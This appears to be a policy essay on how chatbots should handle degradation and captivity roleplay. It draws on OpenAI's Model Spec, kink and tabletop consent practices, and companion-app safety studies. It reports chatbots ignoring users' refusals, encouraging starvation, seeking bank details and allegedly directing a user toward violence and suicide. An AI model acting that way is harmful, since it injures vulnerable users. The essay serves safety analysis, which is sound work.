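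Some of the additions are relevant to power-imbalance roleplay. A new subsection, "consider context carefully", explains how the model should use earlier conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what someone wants. This should help it distinguish the professor from the woman who hates herself. It could also lead to mistakes, because a user who was miserable in March may want a sneering chess critic in October just for fun. Mowshowitz reports that the Spec warns the model against overgeneralising from a user's history.

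The new version also discusses requests that people might regret. According to Mowshowitz, the model should check with someone when it expects that they might not endorse their request on reflection. It can raise considerations the person has overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they would decide as a decision they have made. If a user asks for contempt, this supports asking a question ("Do you want this as a game, or are you having a bad night?") rather than silently refusing. This seems to be the closest OpenAI's published guidance comes to a check-in, though nothing in the passage is specific to roleplay.

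### The story of adult mode

After OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec in May 2024, many users and developers asked the company for a "grown-up mode". In both 2025 versions, OpenAI said it was exploring how to allow erotica and gore in age-appropriate contexts while strictly forbidding uses such as sexual deepfakes and revenge porn.

In mid-October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults. Users expected it in December, but it didn't arrive then. Built In's *ChatGPT Is Relaxing Its Rules Around Sexual Content* reports that Fidji Simo, the head of the company's applications business, said "adult mode" would launch in early 2026.

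By then, OpenAI's advisers on well-being worried that erotic chat would make some users emotionally dependent and that minors would gain access. Theant worry about minors was hard to dismiss given the error rate of the company's age estimates. Investors and employees also objected, according to The Decoder. The plan was technically difficult too, because OpenAI had spent years training its models to avoid this material. The company shelved it in March 2026.

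The company's published documents since then show more work on restrictions for teenagers than on freedoms for adults. Its model release notes up to August 2026 describe clearer principles for how the model should relate to teens and don't mention adult mode. The usage policies of November 2026 neither promise nor forbid erotica for adults. In practice, an adult who wants a sexual captivity scene is therefore in about the same position as in early 2025, before the announcement.

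Even if adult mode had launched, that user might not have gotten what he wanted. The Spec puts erotica and depicted sexual non-consent in the same rule, but its comments on a grown-up mode mention only erotica and gore. OpenAI could have allowed explicit scenes between willing characters while still forbidding the scene with the captive. Non-sexual degradation never depended on adult mode, because users could already get insults by explicitly asking for them.

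### Where the rules and the products differ

The announcement confused customers. In a post on the company's user forum, *OpenAI: The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*, one customer describes asking ChatGPT about the promised December rollout. ChatGPT replied that it would never allow explicit content again. The user then asked what OpenAI meant by erotica.

A model's statement about its maker's plans is poor evidence of those plans, because the model may have no information about them. The complaint is better evidence that people couldn't work out the rule from the available statements. Altman had promised "erotica", while the Spec allowed a steamy story without explicit detail, and many readers would call that erotica too. The refusal may have been correct, since the system-level rule was still in force and adult mode didn't exist.

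OpenAI admits that its models don't always follow its rules. The October 2025 Spec says that production models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, says the company made the same admission about the new version a year later and added that it was exploring new training methods to help models absorb the principles. An operator can therefore learn from a published rule what OpenAI intends and what it would regard as a mistake, but not how often that mistake happens.

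A model can err by refusing a request that the rule permits, such as one to roast the professor, or by fulfilling one that the rule forbids. In April 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that a bug had let ChatGPT write erotica for accounts registered to minors, which its policy prohibited. Character.AI and Replika users have complained of similar failures.

Complaints rarely show which part of the product failed. When ChatGPT refuses a violent scene, the model may have misapplied its rule, a classifier may have blocked the reply, or the age-prediction system may have mistaken an adult for a teenager. In a product built on the model, the operator's instructions can also cause a refusal. These refusals look much the same to the user, but each fault needs a different fix. Providers could make the cause easier to identify by telling users whether a refusal comes from a rule for everyone, a setting on their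 account or the operator's choice.

### What the policies leave out

Most published policies describe what a reply may contain. They give much less guidance on how a scene should proceed, and a scene can go wrong even if no single reply breaks a rule.

The clearest omission is a rule for stop signals. OpenAI's general rules imply that a user can stop a scene by writing out of character that she wants to, because a later instruction overrides an earlier one from the same person. But the instruction can be hard to recognise. The October 2025 Spec gives quoted text no authority, so a captive's line in quotation marks ("Stop, I'll talk") shouldn't count as an order to the model. If the user leaves out the quotation marks, the general rule doesn't establish whether she or her character is speaking. A policy for roleplay would need to specify what the model should do when it can't tell. It should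 stop, because an unnecessary pause does the user very little harm.

Check-ins also get little attention, and one existing rule could accidentally discourage them. Under the Spec's section on illicit behaviour, the model should never ask about a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse, so that people aren't interrogated about innocent requests. In a check-in, the model instead asks whether the user still wants something it has already agreed to. A model trained on the rule might learn to avoid these questions too, so it would help to state the difference.

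Escalation is harder to write a rule for. A user might ask for a stern boss, who then becomes a little crueller in each reply until he is screaming at her. A rule applied to one reply at a time can't catch this, because no single step is large. The Spec's advice on ambiguous changes of subject may even make the problem worse. Under that advice, the model should assume that earlier context still applies when that is plausible. This is sensible for a coding question, but in a roleplay the model could treat permission for one insult as permission for dozens more. Chatbots on FlowGPT often introduced sexual content that the user had not written. Few policies specify how far a character may go beyond what the user began.

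Agreed limits can also be lost during a long scene. The Spec explains that when a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the system cuts it down, favouring the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know which parts remain. A hard limit set in the first message, such as no choking, may be kept because it is relevant, but it could also be cut because it is old. An operator could avoid this by storing limits separately and supplying them to the model with every reply, which nothing in OpenAI's rules prevents.

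No single rule covers orders that the user is meant to carry out in real life. OpenAI's usage policies forbid promoting disordered eating and exploiting people's vulnerabilities, which should cover a master character who tells the user to skip dinner or send him money. An order to stay up until three or text an ex is less obviously harmful, and the policies don't address whether being part of a game makes it acceptable.

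## Consent practices from kink communities and role-playing games

Chatbot policies seldom cover how a cruel scene should begin, change or end. Kink communities, whose members practise bondage, dominance, submission or sadomasochism (BDSM) by agreement, have developed methods for handling these scenes when someone plays a captor or a strict master with a real partner. Tabletop gamers and writers of fan fiction have separate tools for handling dark material. People designed all these methods for use with other people, so only some of them suit a chatbot.

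### From "safe, sane and consensual" to the 4Cs

In August 1983 Gay Male S/M Activists, a New York group, declared its interest in "safe, sane, and consensual S/M". The activist david stein says in *Safe Sane Consensual* (2000) that he probably coined the phrase, borrowing from the American custom of wishing people a "safe and sane" Fourth of July. "Safe" meant knowing the risks and taking precautions, and "sane" mostly meant being able to tell fantasy from reality. The group left "consensual" vague and never discussed whether people had to keep renewing their consent.

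The slogan was meant to distinguish what the group's members did from abuse, at a time when outsiders associated sadomasochism with violent criminals. Activists used it to publicise their contingent in a 1987 gay rights march on Washington, and *Creating a National BDSM Organization, 1987–89* credits delegates at a later conference in Dallas with popularising it. stein complains that people then began using it against anyone whose tastes offended them.

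"Risk-aware consensual kink", or RACK, replaced "safe" and "sane" in the older phrase "safe, sane and consensual". Its inventor, Gary Switch, argues in *Origin of RACK* (reposted in 2006) that nothing is perfectly safe. He notes that mountaineers don't call their sport safe, but they study its dangers and train for them. He also says people can't validly consent to something without knowing what might go wrong. He dropped "sane" because people disagree about what it covers. *Kink Culture*, a briefing for counsellors, adds that many people avoid the word because it seems to stigmatise practitioners with a history of mental illness.

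In *From "SSC" and "RACK" to the "4Cs"*, Williams, Thomas and colleagues (2014) proposed caring, communication, consent and caution, because two people could satisfy RACK by exchanging accurate information without caring about each other at all. They preferred "caution" to "risk" because they thought "risk" tied people too closely to a medical view of kink.

They also tried to define "consent" more precisely. Surface consent is a yes or no to an invitation. Scene consent covers what will happen and how to call it off. Deep consent is harder to establish, because someone who is sobbing and overwhelmed may be unable to use the stop signal, and may decide only days later whether she had really consented. A partner who relies only on the signal can therefore miss when the scene should end.

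### A negotiation, step by step

The National Coalition for Sexual Freedom's *BDSM Glossary and Resources* (2022) defines negotiation as discussing and agreeing on the activities "as equals" before a scene. If two partners want to play a warlord and a captured spy, the warlord's authority therefore begins only after they have finished negotiating.

Two partners planning an interrogation scene start by discussing what each of them wants. She may like the idea of being shouted at and feeling helpless, while he is looking forward to a slow battle of wits. "An interrogation" could describe either scene, so it helps if each of them says what appeals to them.

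A hard limit is something a participant rules out entirely, such as a slap in the face or any mention of their real family. A soft limit is something they accept only with care or under stated conditions, such as a blindfold as long as their partner keeps talking to them. Williams and colleagues note that limits vary with mood, experience and partner, so last month's list may be out of date.

Then they agree on a stop signal. A mailing-list post on the history of the term *safe word* quotes the writer Pat Califia, who explained in 1981 that a safe word lets the submissive partner protest or resist without halting the scene. The person playing the spy can shout "no" as part of the story because she has a different word for stopping it. If she is gagged, she needs a gesture or an object to drop instead.

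Many people use traffic-light safewords. "Red" ends the scene, "yellow" means slow down or talk, and "green" means carry on. Yellow is useful because someone may be reluctant to end the scene over a minor problem such as a cramped wrist. Some practitioners dislike codes altogether. One of them, Grey, describes in a post reprinted by stein how they gave up safewords in favour of plain English such as "I'm having trouble with this". That works when nobody could mistake the sentence for a character's line.

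After a scene, the partners look after each other, a practice called aftercare. They drop their roles, perhaps fetch a blanket and some water, and talk about how it went. *Sexual Consent Norms in a Sexually Diverse Sample* (Harris, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2023) describes such conversations as a way to confirm that the experience was consensual. Williams and colleagues observe that these conversations can also change how the submissive partner sees the scene. The dominant partner might learn that they went too far, or might manipulate the submissive partner into believing otherwise.

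### How often people break agreed limits

The National Coalition for Sexual Freedom, an American advocacy group, has surveyed people in kink communities several times. In 2012, 33% of respondents said that someone had broken a limit they had negotiated or ignored their safeword. *Consent Violations Survey* (Wright, Stambaugh and Cox, 2015) found that the figure was 29% among 4,503 people in 2014. About 25% reported a broken limit and 13% reported an ignored safeword or sign, with some reporting both.

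*Sexual Violence and Nonconsensual Experiences Among Alt-Sex Communities' Members* (Wright, 2022) describes a later survey of 2,996 people. It found that 26% had experienced a consent violation within these communities and 34% had been sexually assaulted as adults outside them. The three surveys don't establish a downward trend, because they recruited people differently and didn't all ask the same questions.

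These percentages cover each person's whole history of kink, so they can't show how often a given scene goes wrong. A survey about consent violations also attracts people who have experienced one, but misses those who were upset enough to leave the community.

The 2014 survey asked for reasons from people whose limits had been broken and, separately, from people who admitted breaking someone else's.

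| Reason given | Limits broken (1,018 people) | Broke someone's limits (97 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation or coercion | 33% | 0% |
| Attack by a predator | 26% | 0% |
| Misunderstanding | 15% | 30% |
| Lack of skill or knowledge | 11% | 14% |
| Part of the couple's usual dynamic | 7% | 24% |
| Accident | 6% | 19% |

The two groups weren't describing the same incidents, and people rarely call themselves predators. Still, if the first column is roughly right, most violations were deliberate, and clearer negotiation would have prevented only a minority. In the later survey, nearly 40% attributed their most recent violation to someone being selfish or getting caught up in the moment.

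People can use negotiation to pressure a partner. In 23% of the cases in the 2014 survey, the person who broke the limits had tried to renegotiate them. Only half of the people pressured this way said they were of sound mind at the time, a term that excludes the trance-like state some submissive partners enter. This is a good reason to settle limits beforehand and not loosen them during a scene.

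Community reputation gave little protection. Only 28% of those whose limits were broken had asked for references about the other person, and 82% of the references they received were favourable or neutral. The survey data can't show how many scenes bad references prevented, so references may be more useful than these figures suggest. But one in five of the people who broke limits held a leadership role in a kink group or event at the time. In the National Coalition for Sexual Freedom's incident reports for 2025, organisers made up 11% of those accused, down from 20% in the previous few years.

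Newcomers are especially at risk of consent violations. In 72% of cases, the first violation happened before the person joined any kink group or site, or within three years of joining. Many chatbot users presumably have no such community to learn from, so developers can't assume they know what a soft limit is.

Good rules don't guarantee that people follow them. In a sample of 388 people, Harris and colleagues found that members of BDSM communities considered explicit talk about consent more normal than others did, but were not clearly more likely to describe having had such a talk with their latest new partner. *Running the Yellow Light* (Johnson, 2025), a survey of 1,118 people, found negligible differences in consent between those who practised BDSM and those who didn't. Among practitioners, people in dominant roles had less positive attitudes to consent and communicated less about it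 than people in submissive roles.

People in kink communities can practise sexual choking without enough awareness of its risks. *Choking Survey Report* (Moxie, Wright and colleagues, 2026) found that 47% of the 1,700 people surveyed from these communities had received no safety or consent information before their first experience of choking. Only 38% listed agreeing on a safeword among their ways of getting consent, and about a fifth discussed the health risks thoroughly beforehand. Among people who only choked others, 31% rated loss of consciousness as a high risk, compared with 40% of people who were only choked. A safeword is also a poor safeguard during choking, because someone short of oxygen may be unable to use it.

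Some couples give up the stop signal in a practice called consensual non-consent, in which one person agrees in advance that she can't withdraw consent until the scene is over. About 40% of the 2014 respondents had tried it. Of those, 22% had had a limit broken in a kink scene of any kind, compared with 29% of those who hadn't tried it. Wright and colleagues suggest that the extra negotiation may help. Another possible explanation is that people who have had a limit broken avoid such scenes. Gil Kessler, a former president of stein's group, rejects the practice because he thinks nobody can consent to give up the right of consent.

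### Lines, veils and the X-Card

Tabletop role-players invent a story together as they talk, usually with one person, the game master, running the world. In 2003 the game designer Ron Edwards introduced two ways to control content, lines and veils, in a supplement on sex for his game *Sorcerer*. *The Discourse of Player Safety in the Forge Diaspora, 2003-2013* (White, 2020) traces their history. A line excludes something from the story completely, much like a hard limit. A veil, which is one way to handle a soft limit, allows it to happen without detailed description, as when a film cuts away before a sex scene.

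Lines can be ambiguous even when they seem clear. In *Safety Tools for Simulations and Role-Playing Games*, John Stavropoulos recalls a player who asked for no non-consensual sex in a comedy game, then had her own character attempt a sexual assault. She had meant that nobody should do it to her character. Stavropoulos adds that people often don't know what they want to exclude until they see it, and that listing forbidden subjects can make everyone think about them.

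Stavropoulos created the X-Card for games at conventions, where people often play with strangers and a game master might ignore their complaints. The group puts a card marked with an X on the table. Anyone can tap it without giving a reason, and the players then remove whatever has just come up and carry on. One player who was trying to quit smoking used it when a character was smoking. Stavropoulos likes to use the card on himself early in a game so that tapping it seems ordinary, and he considers the short speech that introduces the card more important than the card itself.

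Rascal's *The X-Card was created because Dave didn't like the vibe* reports that such safety tools are now common in tabletop games, but they have angered some players. White quotes people who thought the X-Card treated adults like children, let one person spoil a game that others had prepared, or removed the uncomfortable choices that made a story worth playing. A prominent member of a game-design forum tore up a card in front of Stavropoulos. Many critics said players should simply talk to each other. White points out that these critics mostly imagined a stable group of friends, while Stavropoulos was thinking of strangers at a convention.

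Critics also say the card can fail players who are already very distressed. Such players may need help, and may feel brushed aside if the group removes a passage and carries on playing. Stavropoulos accepts this and tells groups to take a break when someone needs one. He warns that "you didn't use the X-Card" is no defence when a player complains afterwards. The card can also make play more intense because people feel safer going further, so he tells players not to use it to push boundaries.

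### Content tags in fan fiction

Fan-fiction writers were putting warnings at the top of stories on mailing lists and online journals well before Archive of Our Own, a large volunteer-run site, opened to the public in 2009. The archive requires authors either to use its standard warnings, one of which covers rape and non-consent, or to state that they have chosen not to warn. Authors can add their own tags, such as "dubious consent" for a scene where a character's agreement is in doubt. Readers can search for a warning or tag, or filter it out.

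Tags let some readers choose dark stories and others avoid them, without anyone banning the stories. But "dubious consent" can cover anything from a drunken kiss to blackmail, and a notice that the author has chosen not to give warnings leaves readers unsure what the story contains. Some writers also dislike tags that give away the plot.

Tags would work well on a chatbot character's opening screen, but they describe a finished story, and a roleplay can change direction in any reply. A "kidnapping" tag wouldn't prepare a user for a captor who starts mocking her weight, so choosing the tag is closer to surface consent than to agreeing on a scene.

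### What carries over to a chatbot

Written limits may work even better with a chatbot than with a person. Someone who would be embarrassed to read a list of twenty limits to a new partner can type it to a chatbot without disappointing anyone. The *Sorcerer*-style distinction between excluding something and leaving it undescribed is also easy to put in writing. Users also need to specify whether a limit applies to their own character or to everyone in the story, as the example of the player in the comedy game shows.

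A visible stop signal also carries over well to AI roleplay. With a button outside the story, there is no doubt about whether the user or her character said "stop". Text also makes it easier to edit out unwelcome content, as the X-Card does, since a model can replace a paragraph and continue from the line before. Removing a paragraph and ending the scene are different requests, so a product could reasonably offer both.

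Much of what a good human partner does is harder for an AI to reproduce. He can see the spy's shoulders tense or hear her breathing change, and can stop before she asks. In a chat, a user who goes quiet for ten minutes may be making tea or crying, so it is harder to recognise the case that Williams and colleagues worry about, in which someone is too overwhelmed to use the signal.

A human partner also risks feeling terrible, losing the relationship or being prosecuted if he hurts her. A model faces none of these risks, and the company, which does face legal and commercial ones, isn't watching the scene as it happens. But a model doesn't get drunk or carried away by lust, which removes some of the motives in the surveys. That is only partly reassuring, because Replika's chatbot ignored refusals anyway.

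A chatbot also has no reputation in a community where its past partners know each other. This may matter less than it seems, since references worked poorly in the 2014 survey. A provider could do better by measuring and publishing how often its model continues after a stop signal, which no kink club can do for its members.

The most important loss is a partner who can refuse. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy lists negotiating as equals among the signs that distinguish consensual BDSM from abuse. Whether or not an AI can consent, a model trained to go along with users is a weak check on what they ask for. The woman who hates herself could complete every step of the negotiation sincerely. She could ask for contempt, exclude any mention of her mother and choose a safeword. A partner who cared about her might still say "not tonight". Scene consent can't provide that judgment,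 so a chatbot needs a separate rule about when to decline.

A model should be more cautious than a human partner about giving orders for the user to carry out in real life. A written scene in which a captor chokes a captive can't cut off anyone's air, but if a model playing a strict master tells a user who is alone to choke herself, nobody is there to notice if she passes out. Moxie and colleagues say there is no safe way to engage in sexual choking even with a partner, so a model should never order a user to choke herself, whatever she has agreed to.

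### Affirmative consent for software

Some researchers want companion apps to adopt affirmative consent, the standard under which silence or a lack of protest doesn't count as agreement. Afsaneh Razi, who helped lead the study of Replika reviews, calls for this in Drexel University's *What Happens When a Companion Chatbot Crosses the Line?* and also wants the program to stop when a user withdraws consent. Under this standard, a chatbot would need a yes from the user before it introduced sexual content or abuse, and continuing to type wouldn't count as a yes.

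Many kink practitioners use a checklist called FRIES, under which consent should be freely given, reversible, informed, enthusiastic and specific. Several of these conditions apply directly to chatbots. Choosing a "romantic partner" setting isn't specific enough to cover an assault scene, and consent isn't reversible if the chatbot ignores "no". Consent is hardly informed if the character's creator can't predict what it will say. Enthusiasm is harder to judge, because a user playing a captive is supposed to sound unwilling. The user has to express enthusiasm out of character, preferably before the scene begins.

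Kink practitioners avoid most interruptions by settling the main questions before a scene. Constant questions during roleplay could disrupt the story and make a character such as the warlord less frightening. Harris and colleagues cite research in which people found explicit talk about consent awkward and disruptive even in ordinary sex. The user could agree in advance to insults about the spy's competence and loyalty, and the model would need to ask again only if the story was heading somewhere she hadn't agreed to, such as insults about her own life.

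## Writing the rule: which requests to accept, adjust or decline

Two people planning a scene can each decide against it on a given night, but a model has to learn that judgment, so its provider needs to write a rule that trainers can teach and auditors can test. Telling the model to be helpful and safe would leave nearly everything open. OpenAI argues in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that people disagree about what those words require, and that without more specific rules the model would make all the decisions and nobody could debate them.

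For power-imbalance roleplay, a policy writer could have the model work through six questions in this order:

1. Is the scene sexual, with a character who is a minor or of doubtful age, or does the user seem to be a minor? If so, decline.
2. Would the scene sexualise or degrade a real, identifiable person other than the user? If so, decline and offer an invented character.
3. Does the product permit this content? If it permits only part of it, take part with less detail.
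4. Is the text a plan, threat or rehearsal aimed at someone real? If so, decline.
5. Would a character direct the user's body, money, sleep, medication or contacts outside the chat? If so, take part without those orders.
6. Does the user show distress, current abuse or self-punishment? If so, pause and ask, or decline if the signs are strong.

If every answer is no and the product permits the scene, the model should play it as requested.

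The questions about minors and real people come first because they protect people the user can't consent for. The question about the product comes next because the operator's instructions usually answer it, so the model doesn't have to guess about the user. For the other questions, the model has to look more closely at what the text is for and how the user is doing. Judging a stranger's state of mind is intrusive and often goes wrong, so it makes sense to do it only for scenes that would otherwise go ahead.

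Immediate danger has to override this order. If someone gives a homework helper a detailed plan to hurt his neighbour, replying only that the app doesn't offer roleplay would ignore the threat to the neighbour. Similarly, a user who asks for a forbidden scene and mentions wanting to die needs help with the suicidal thoughts, even though the AI would decline the scene anyway.

### What counts as a yes

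A character's stated age is weak evidence of adulthood if everything else in the description suggests a child. When there is real doubt, the model should decline the sexual scene and not ask the user for the character's age. The user's own age is harder to judge, because adults also mention exams and parents. When in doubt, a roleplay app can treat the user as under 18, as ChatGPT does, as long as the refusal tells adults how to prove their age.

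People can be identifiable without being named. "My landlady at number 12" identifies her to anyone who knows the street. The question covers only scenes that sexualise or degrade a real person, because a ban on every mention of real people would be too broad. It would rule out ordinary satire, such as mocking a politician's record, and practising a difficult conversation with a real manager, which may be useful.

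The model should treat a plan to harm a real person differently from an unflattering portrait of one. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT fuelled a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote a "personalized plan" to help her murder him. A thriller about a murder doesn't need a real person's address, their daily routine or a date next week. When such details appear, the model should decline without asking whether the user is serious, because a user who is serious has good reason to deny it.

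To judge whether a user is distressed, the model should look at what she says as herself. Begging and trembling can be part of playing a captive, but a user who mentions a fresh injury, or says that her partner hit her last night or that she deserves to suffer, is describing her own life. The same insult can be fun for one user and cruel to another, depending on what each has disclosed. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) therefore classifies users' disclosures together with the chatbot's replies, across whole conversations.

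Harsh language is a poor guide to harm. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) tested companion apps with simulated users in crisis. When these users went from thinking about harm to planning it, shaming replies fell from 1.40 to 0.34 per trial, which would register as an improvement on a filter that detects only insults. But in 170 of the 240 planning-stage trials (71%), the app glorified or normalised harm, moved the user closer to it or supplied a method.

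### Choosing a response

When a scene is acceptable except for its explicitness, the model should take part with less detail. It keeps the plot and the menace but cuts away earlier. It should tell the user it is doing this, or they may keep rephrasing the request.

Pausing the roleplay to ask a question is useful only when the answer could change what the model does. No answer can make a sexual scene about a colleague acceptable, so asking would only invite an argument. When a user has said one worrying thing in an otherwise cheerful chat, a short out-of-character question may be enough to decide whether to continue.

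A good refusal is brief and names the limit, for example, "I won't write this about a real person, but I can do it with someone we invent." It doesn't diagnose the user or suggest that wanting such a scene is shameful. If the user is distressed, the model should decline the scene but continue the conversation, since OpenAI's October 2025 Spec says the model should never change or quit a discussion of someone's mental health. Some evidence suggests that setting a limit works. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) tested Replika with simulated users and found that its replies were rarely harmful when it redirected the user or kept a boundary.

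The model must also repeat the questions during the scene. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as companions, with simulated users who pressed them towards harmful behaviour. On average, the companions behaved unsafely in 9.8% of conversations with one reply and 28.1% of those with seven. In 84% of the unsafe seven-reply conversations, the first reply was safe, so a check on the opening request alone would have missed most of these failures. The rates are probably lower in ordinary use, because most real users aren't trying to make the model fail.

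### Orders the user would carry out in real life

A simple test is whether obeying an order in the roleplay would require the user to do anything besides type. If a warlord orders a captured spy to kneel, the user only has to type that she kneels, but a user who obeys a strict master's order to skip dinner goes hungry.

Fiction is usually safe because nobody acts on it, but a user who asks for a strict master has chosen a game played by obeying, and refusing may feel like spoiling it. If the character orders the user to skip a meal or a dose of medication, the fictional frame doesn't reduce the effect of skipping it, and may make the user more likely to obey.

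Users can also lose track of what is fiction. Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, began using Google's Gemini in August 2025 for shopping, writing and travel planning. According to the lawsuit described in CBS News' *Google faces first lawsuit alleging its AI chatbot encouraged a Florida man*, the chatbot soon talked to him as a romantic partner and sent him on "missions", including one to stage a "catastrophic accident" at Miami's airport to free his "AI wife". Fortune (2026) reports that he travelled to the area in tactical gear. He died by suicide in October, and his family alleges that Gemini directed him to do it.

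These are allegations, and Google replied that Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times. If both accounts are right, the reminders didn't undo the effect of the missions. A model should stop giving such orders rather than rely on disclaimers to offset them. IBTimes UK also reports that Gavalas asked the chatbot directly whether they were roleplaying. A model should answer that question plainly and out of character. Nothing in these reports suggests that he wanted a domination scene, so the case is evidence about chatbots giving orders rather than about kink.

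There are also documented incidents with companion apps. *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026) reports on a filing by Kentucky's attorney general. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) recounts one example, in which a chatbot called a user who was worried about their weight "a whale" and suggested starving for a week or two. The chatbot combined an insult with an order, which is the risk in a humiliation scene. But the circumstances of the chats are unclear, some of the users were children, and Oberoi couldn't reproduce the behaviour in October 2026. 1News (2025) reported similar concerns about Nomi, another companion app.

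In the tests of Replika, which were less dramatic but better controlled, the chatbot continued violent roleplay, encouraged simulated users to share their bank details and described disordered habits as disciplined. None of these sources can show how often real users receive such orders or obey them.

A rule that covers only orders would miss other ways a character can contribute to harm. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) summarises research that identified four roles a chatbot can play in harm: causing it directly, encouraging the user to cause it, providing the means, and supporting harm that the user began. A master character who praises a user for fasting has given no order, but the user will probably fast again. When a simulated user told Replika about drinking every night to cope with flashbacks, it replied, "I'll support you and help you keep this going".

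Banning every real task would also be a mistake. Many adults would enjoy having a haughty duchess tell them to do the washing-up, and doing it is unlikely to harm them. The table suggests which real tasks to allow.

| Area | Acceptable | Not acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Daily tasks | Safe chores the user chose out of character and can skip | New duties that keep growing, or real punishments for missing one |
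| Food, sleep and medication | Reminders of a safe plan the user already has | Fasting, staying awake, or changing a dose |
| Physical risk | Danger to a character | Orders to hurt, restrain or choke oneself, or to drink heavily |
| Money | Fictional fines and debts | Real payments, gifts, subscriptions or bank details |
| Secrecy | Secrets within the plot | Hiding an injury or the chats from a partner, friend or doctor |
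| Contacts | A character's friends and enemies | Orders to text, avoid or drop a real person |

Payments are the hardest of these to settle, because some adults find sending money exciting in itself. An older article in The Daily Beast describes chatbots built for financial domination, in which a submissive sends money to someone who teases and humiliates him. A professional dominatrix charged $5 for access to a chatbot on Character.AI. The chatbot demanded more money but could not check whether the user sent it. Another service charged £1 per minute of generated audio and kept half of the income. One dominatrix worried that a chatbot, unlike her, would continue past a boundary unless instructed not to.

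Adults may spend their money on domination roleplay. But a character that demands real payment is also selling for the company, and it has no way to check whether the user needs the money for rent. A product could let users pay at an ordinary checkout outside the story, up to a limit they set beforehand. The character could then gloat over a fictional tribute as much as the user wants.

Secrecy and isolation can make a character's other orders more dangerous, because they remove the people who might notice that something is wrong. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour among the higher-risk areas for teenagers. Adults are entitled to keep their sex lives private, so secrecy is a problem only when the character orders it. In the Replika tests, the chatbot told a simulated user with a real partner that choosing the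 chatbot instead "could lead to something better". A jealous captor can say such things to the heroine of a story, but the AI should not have him say them to a user who has been talking about her own marriage.

### Six cases

A student preparing for an exam asks for a brutal study coach who will insult him whenever he slacks off. The model should play the coach. The main question is what the coach can order him to do, since those orders would affect how he spends his time outside the chat. It can sneer at his essay plan and hold him to the timetable he wrote, but it shouldn't tell him to work through the night. If he mentions having slept three hours, the coach can contemptuously send him to bed. If he starts calling himself worthless, the model should pause the roleplay and ask how he is.

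A woman turning forty asks the model for a roast of herself to read at her party. She is real and identifiable, but she can consent to jokes about herself, and none of the other questions gives a reason to decline. The model should write it and make it funny. A roast of her brother would need more care because he hasn't agreed to it. The model could still tease him about his cooking and leave out his divorce.

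A novelist asks for a chapter in which a captor threatens the woman he has locked in a cellar. Both characters are invented adults and nobody is being told to do anything in real life, so the model should write the fear and cruelty convincingly. It should use less detail if the chapter becomes more sexual than the product permits. The novelist doesn't have to prove she has a publisher. If she later asks to speak as the captive, the chapter has become a roleplay, and the model should work through the questions again.

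A man wants the model to play his ex-girlfriend, under her full name, and beg while he humiliates her. The model should decline because she can't agree to this, and offer to play an invented character instead. If he adds where she works and when she leaves, the request starts to look like preparation for something real, and the model should withdraw the offer too. A different user might want to practise telling an abusive ex to leave her alone. That scene degrades nobody, so the model can play an unnamed man who interrupts and belittles her, after checking that she isn't in danger now and wants to do this today.

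The woman who has been describing how much she hates herself asks the model to play someone who despises her. The first five questions give no reason to decline, so a model following a policy without the sixth would probably play the scene. The model should decline the scene and talk to her. It might write, "I'm not going to play someone who despises you, because you've been saying these things about yourself all evening. What happened today?"

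A real objection to this refusal is that she is an adult who asked clearly, and she may take it as another rejection. But wrongly refusing her one scene would do less harm than wrongly giving her a tireless critic who knows exactly what she fears about herself. The refusal also needn't be permanent. If she asks for a rude chess critic next month, in a good mood, the AI should keep her earlier messages in mind but not refuse because of them.

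The last user wants a strict master to run his day. He asks for chores, set meals, a bedtime and a £20 fine, payable to the app, whenever he disobeys. The model can agree to the chores and remind him of the bedtime he chose, but it should leave his meals to him and make the fines fictional. It should explain these changes out of character before the scene begins, so that it doesn't have to negotiate them in character.

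### One scene in three products

The same request can call for different responses in different products. For example, an adult might want to play a spy captured by a warlord, in a scene that is part interrogation and part erotic.

| | General assistant | Fiction-writing tool | Adult companion app |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the product permits | Menace and sexual tension, but no explicit detail | What the provider and operator allow in a manuscript | Explicit scenes between adults, if the provider allows them |
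| How the model takes part | As the warlord, or as narrator if it is unsure about the user | Usually as narrator | As the warlord, within limits agreed beforehand |
| What to watch for | Little information about the user's age or mood | A shift from "she" to "you" | Real-life orders and growing dependence |

The rules about minors, real people and plans to cause harm are the same in all three products. An operator can restrict what the model writes but can't remove those rules. The adult app allows the widest range of story content, but the model also needs to pay the closest attention to the user there, because one person may talk to the same warlord character every night for months.

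Two operators could also adopt the same rule and get very different results because they use different models. In tests by Liao and colleagues, unsafe behaviour ranged from 3.8% of conversations for GPT-5.6 Luna to 43.2% for Qwen3-32B, averaged over the four conversation lengths tested.

### Bright lines or judgment

A bright-line rule forbids a type of content in all circumstances, which makes it predictable, easy to test and hard to argue with. OpenAI also points out that a model rarely knows the user's full situation, so written rules help similar requests get similar answers.

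Bright lines fail when they ban something easy to recognise instead of the real problem. A ban on depicted non-consent would block the novelist's chapter but allow the request from the woman who hates herself, since she consents to everything. A ban on the word "starve" would block a story about a siege but still let a character tell a user that real discipline means skipping lunch.

Case-by-case judgment can handle these examples better, but models are often bad at it. *AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) tested 20 models on classifying 2,123 Replika conversations that users had posted on Reddit. Each model wrongly labelled between 3% and 90% of the 465 harmless conversations as harmful. In one, the user and the chatbot acted out a story about escaping a group that wanted a sacrifice, and some models labelled it physical aggression.

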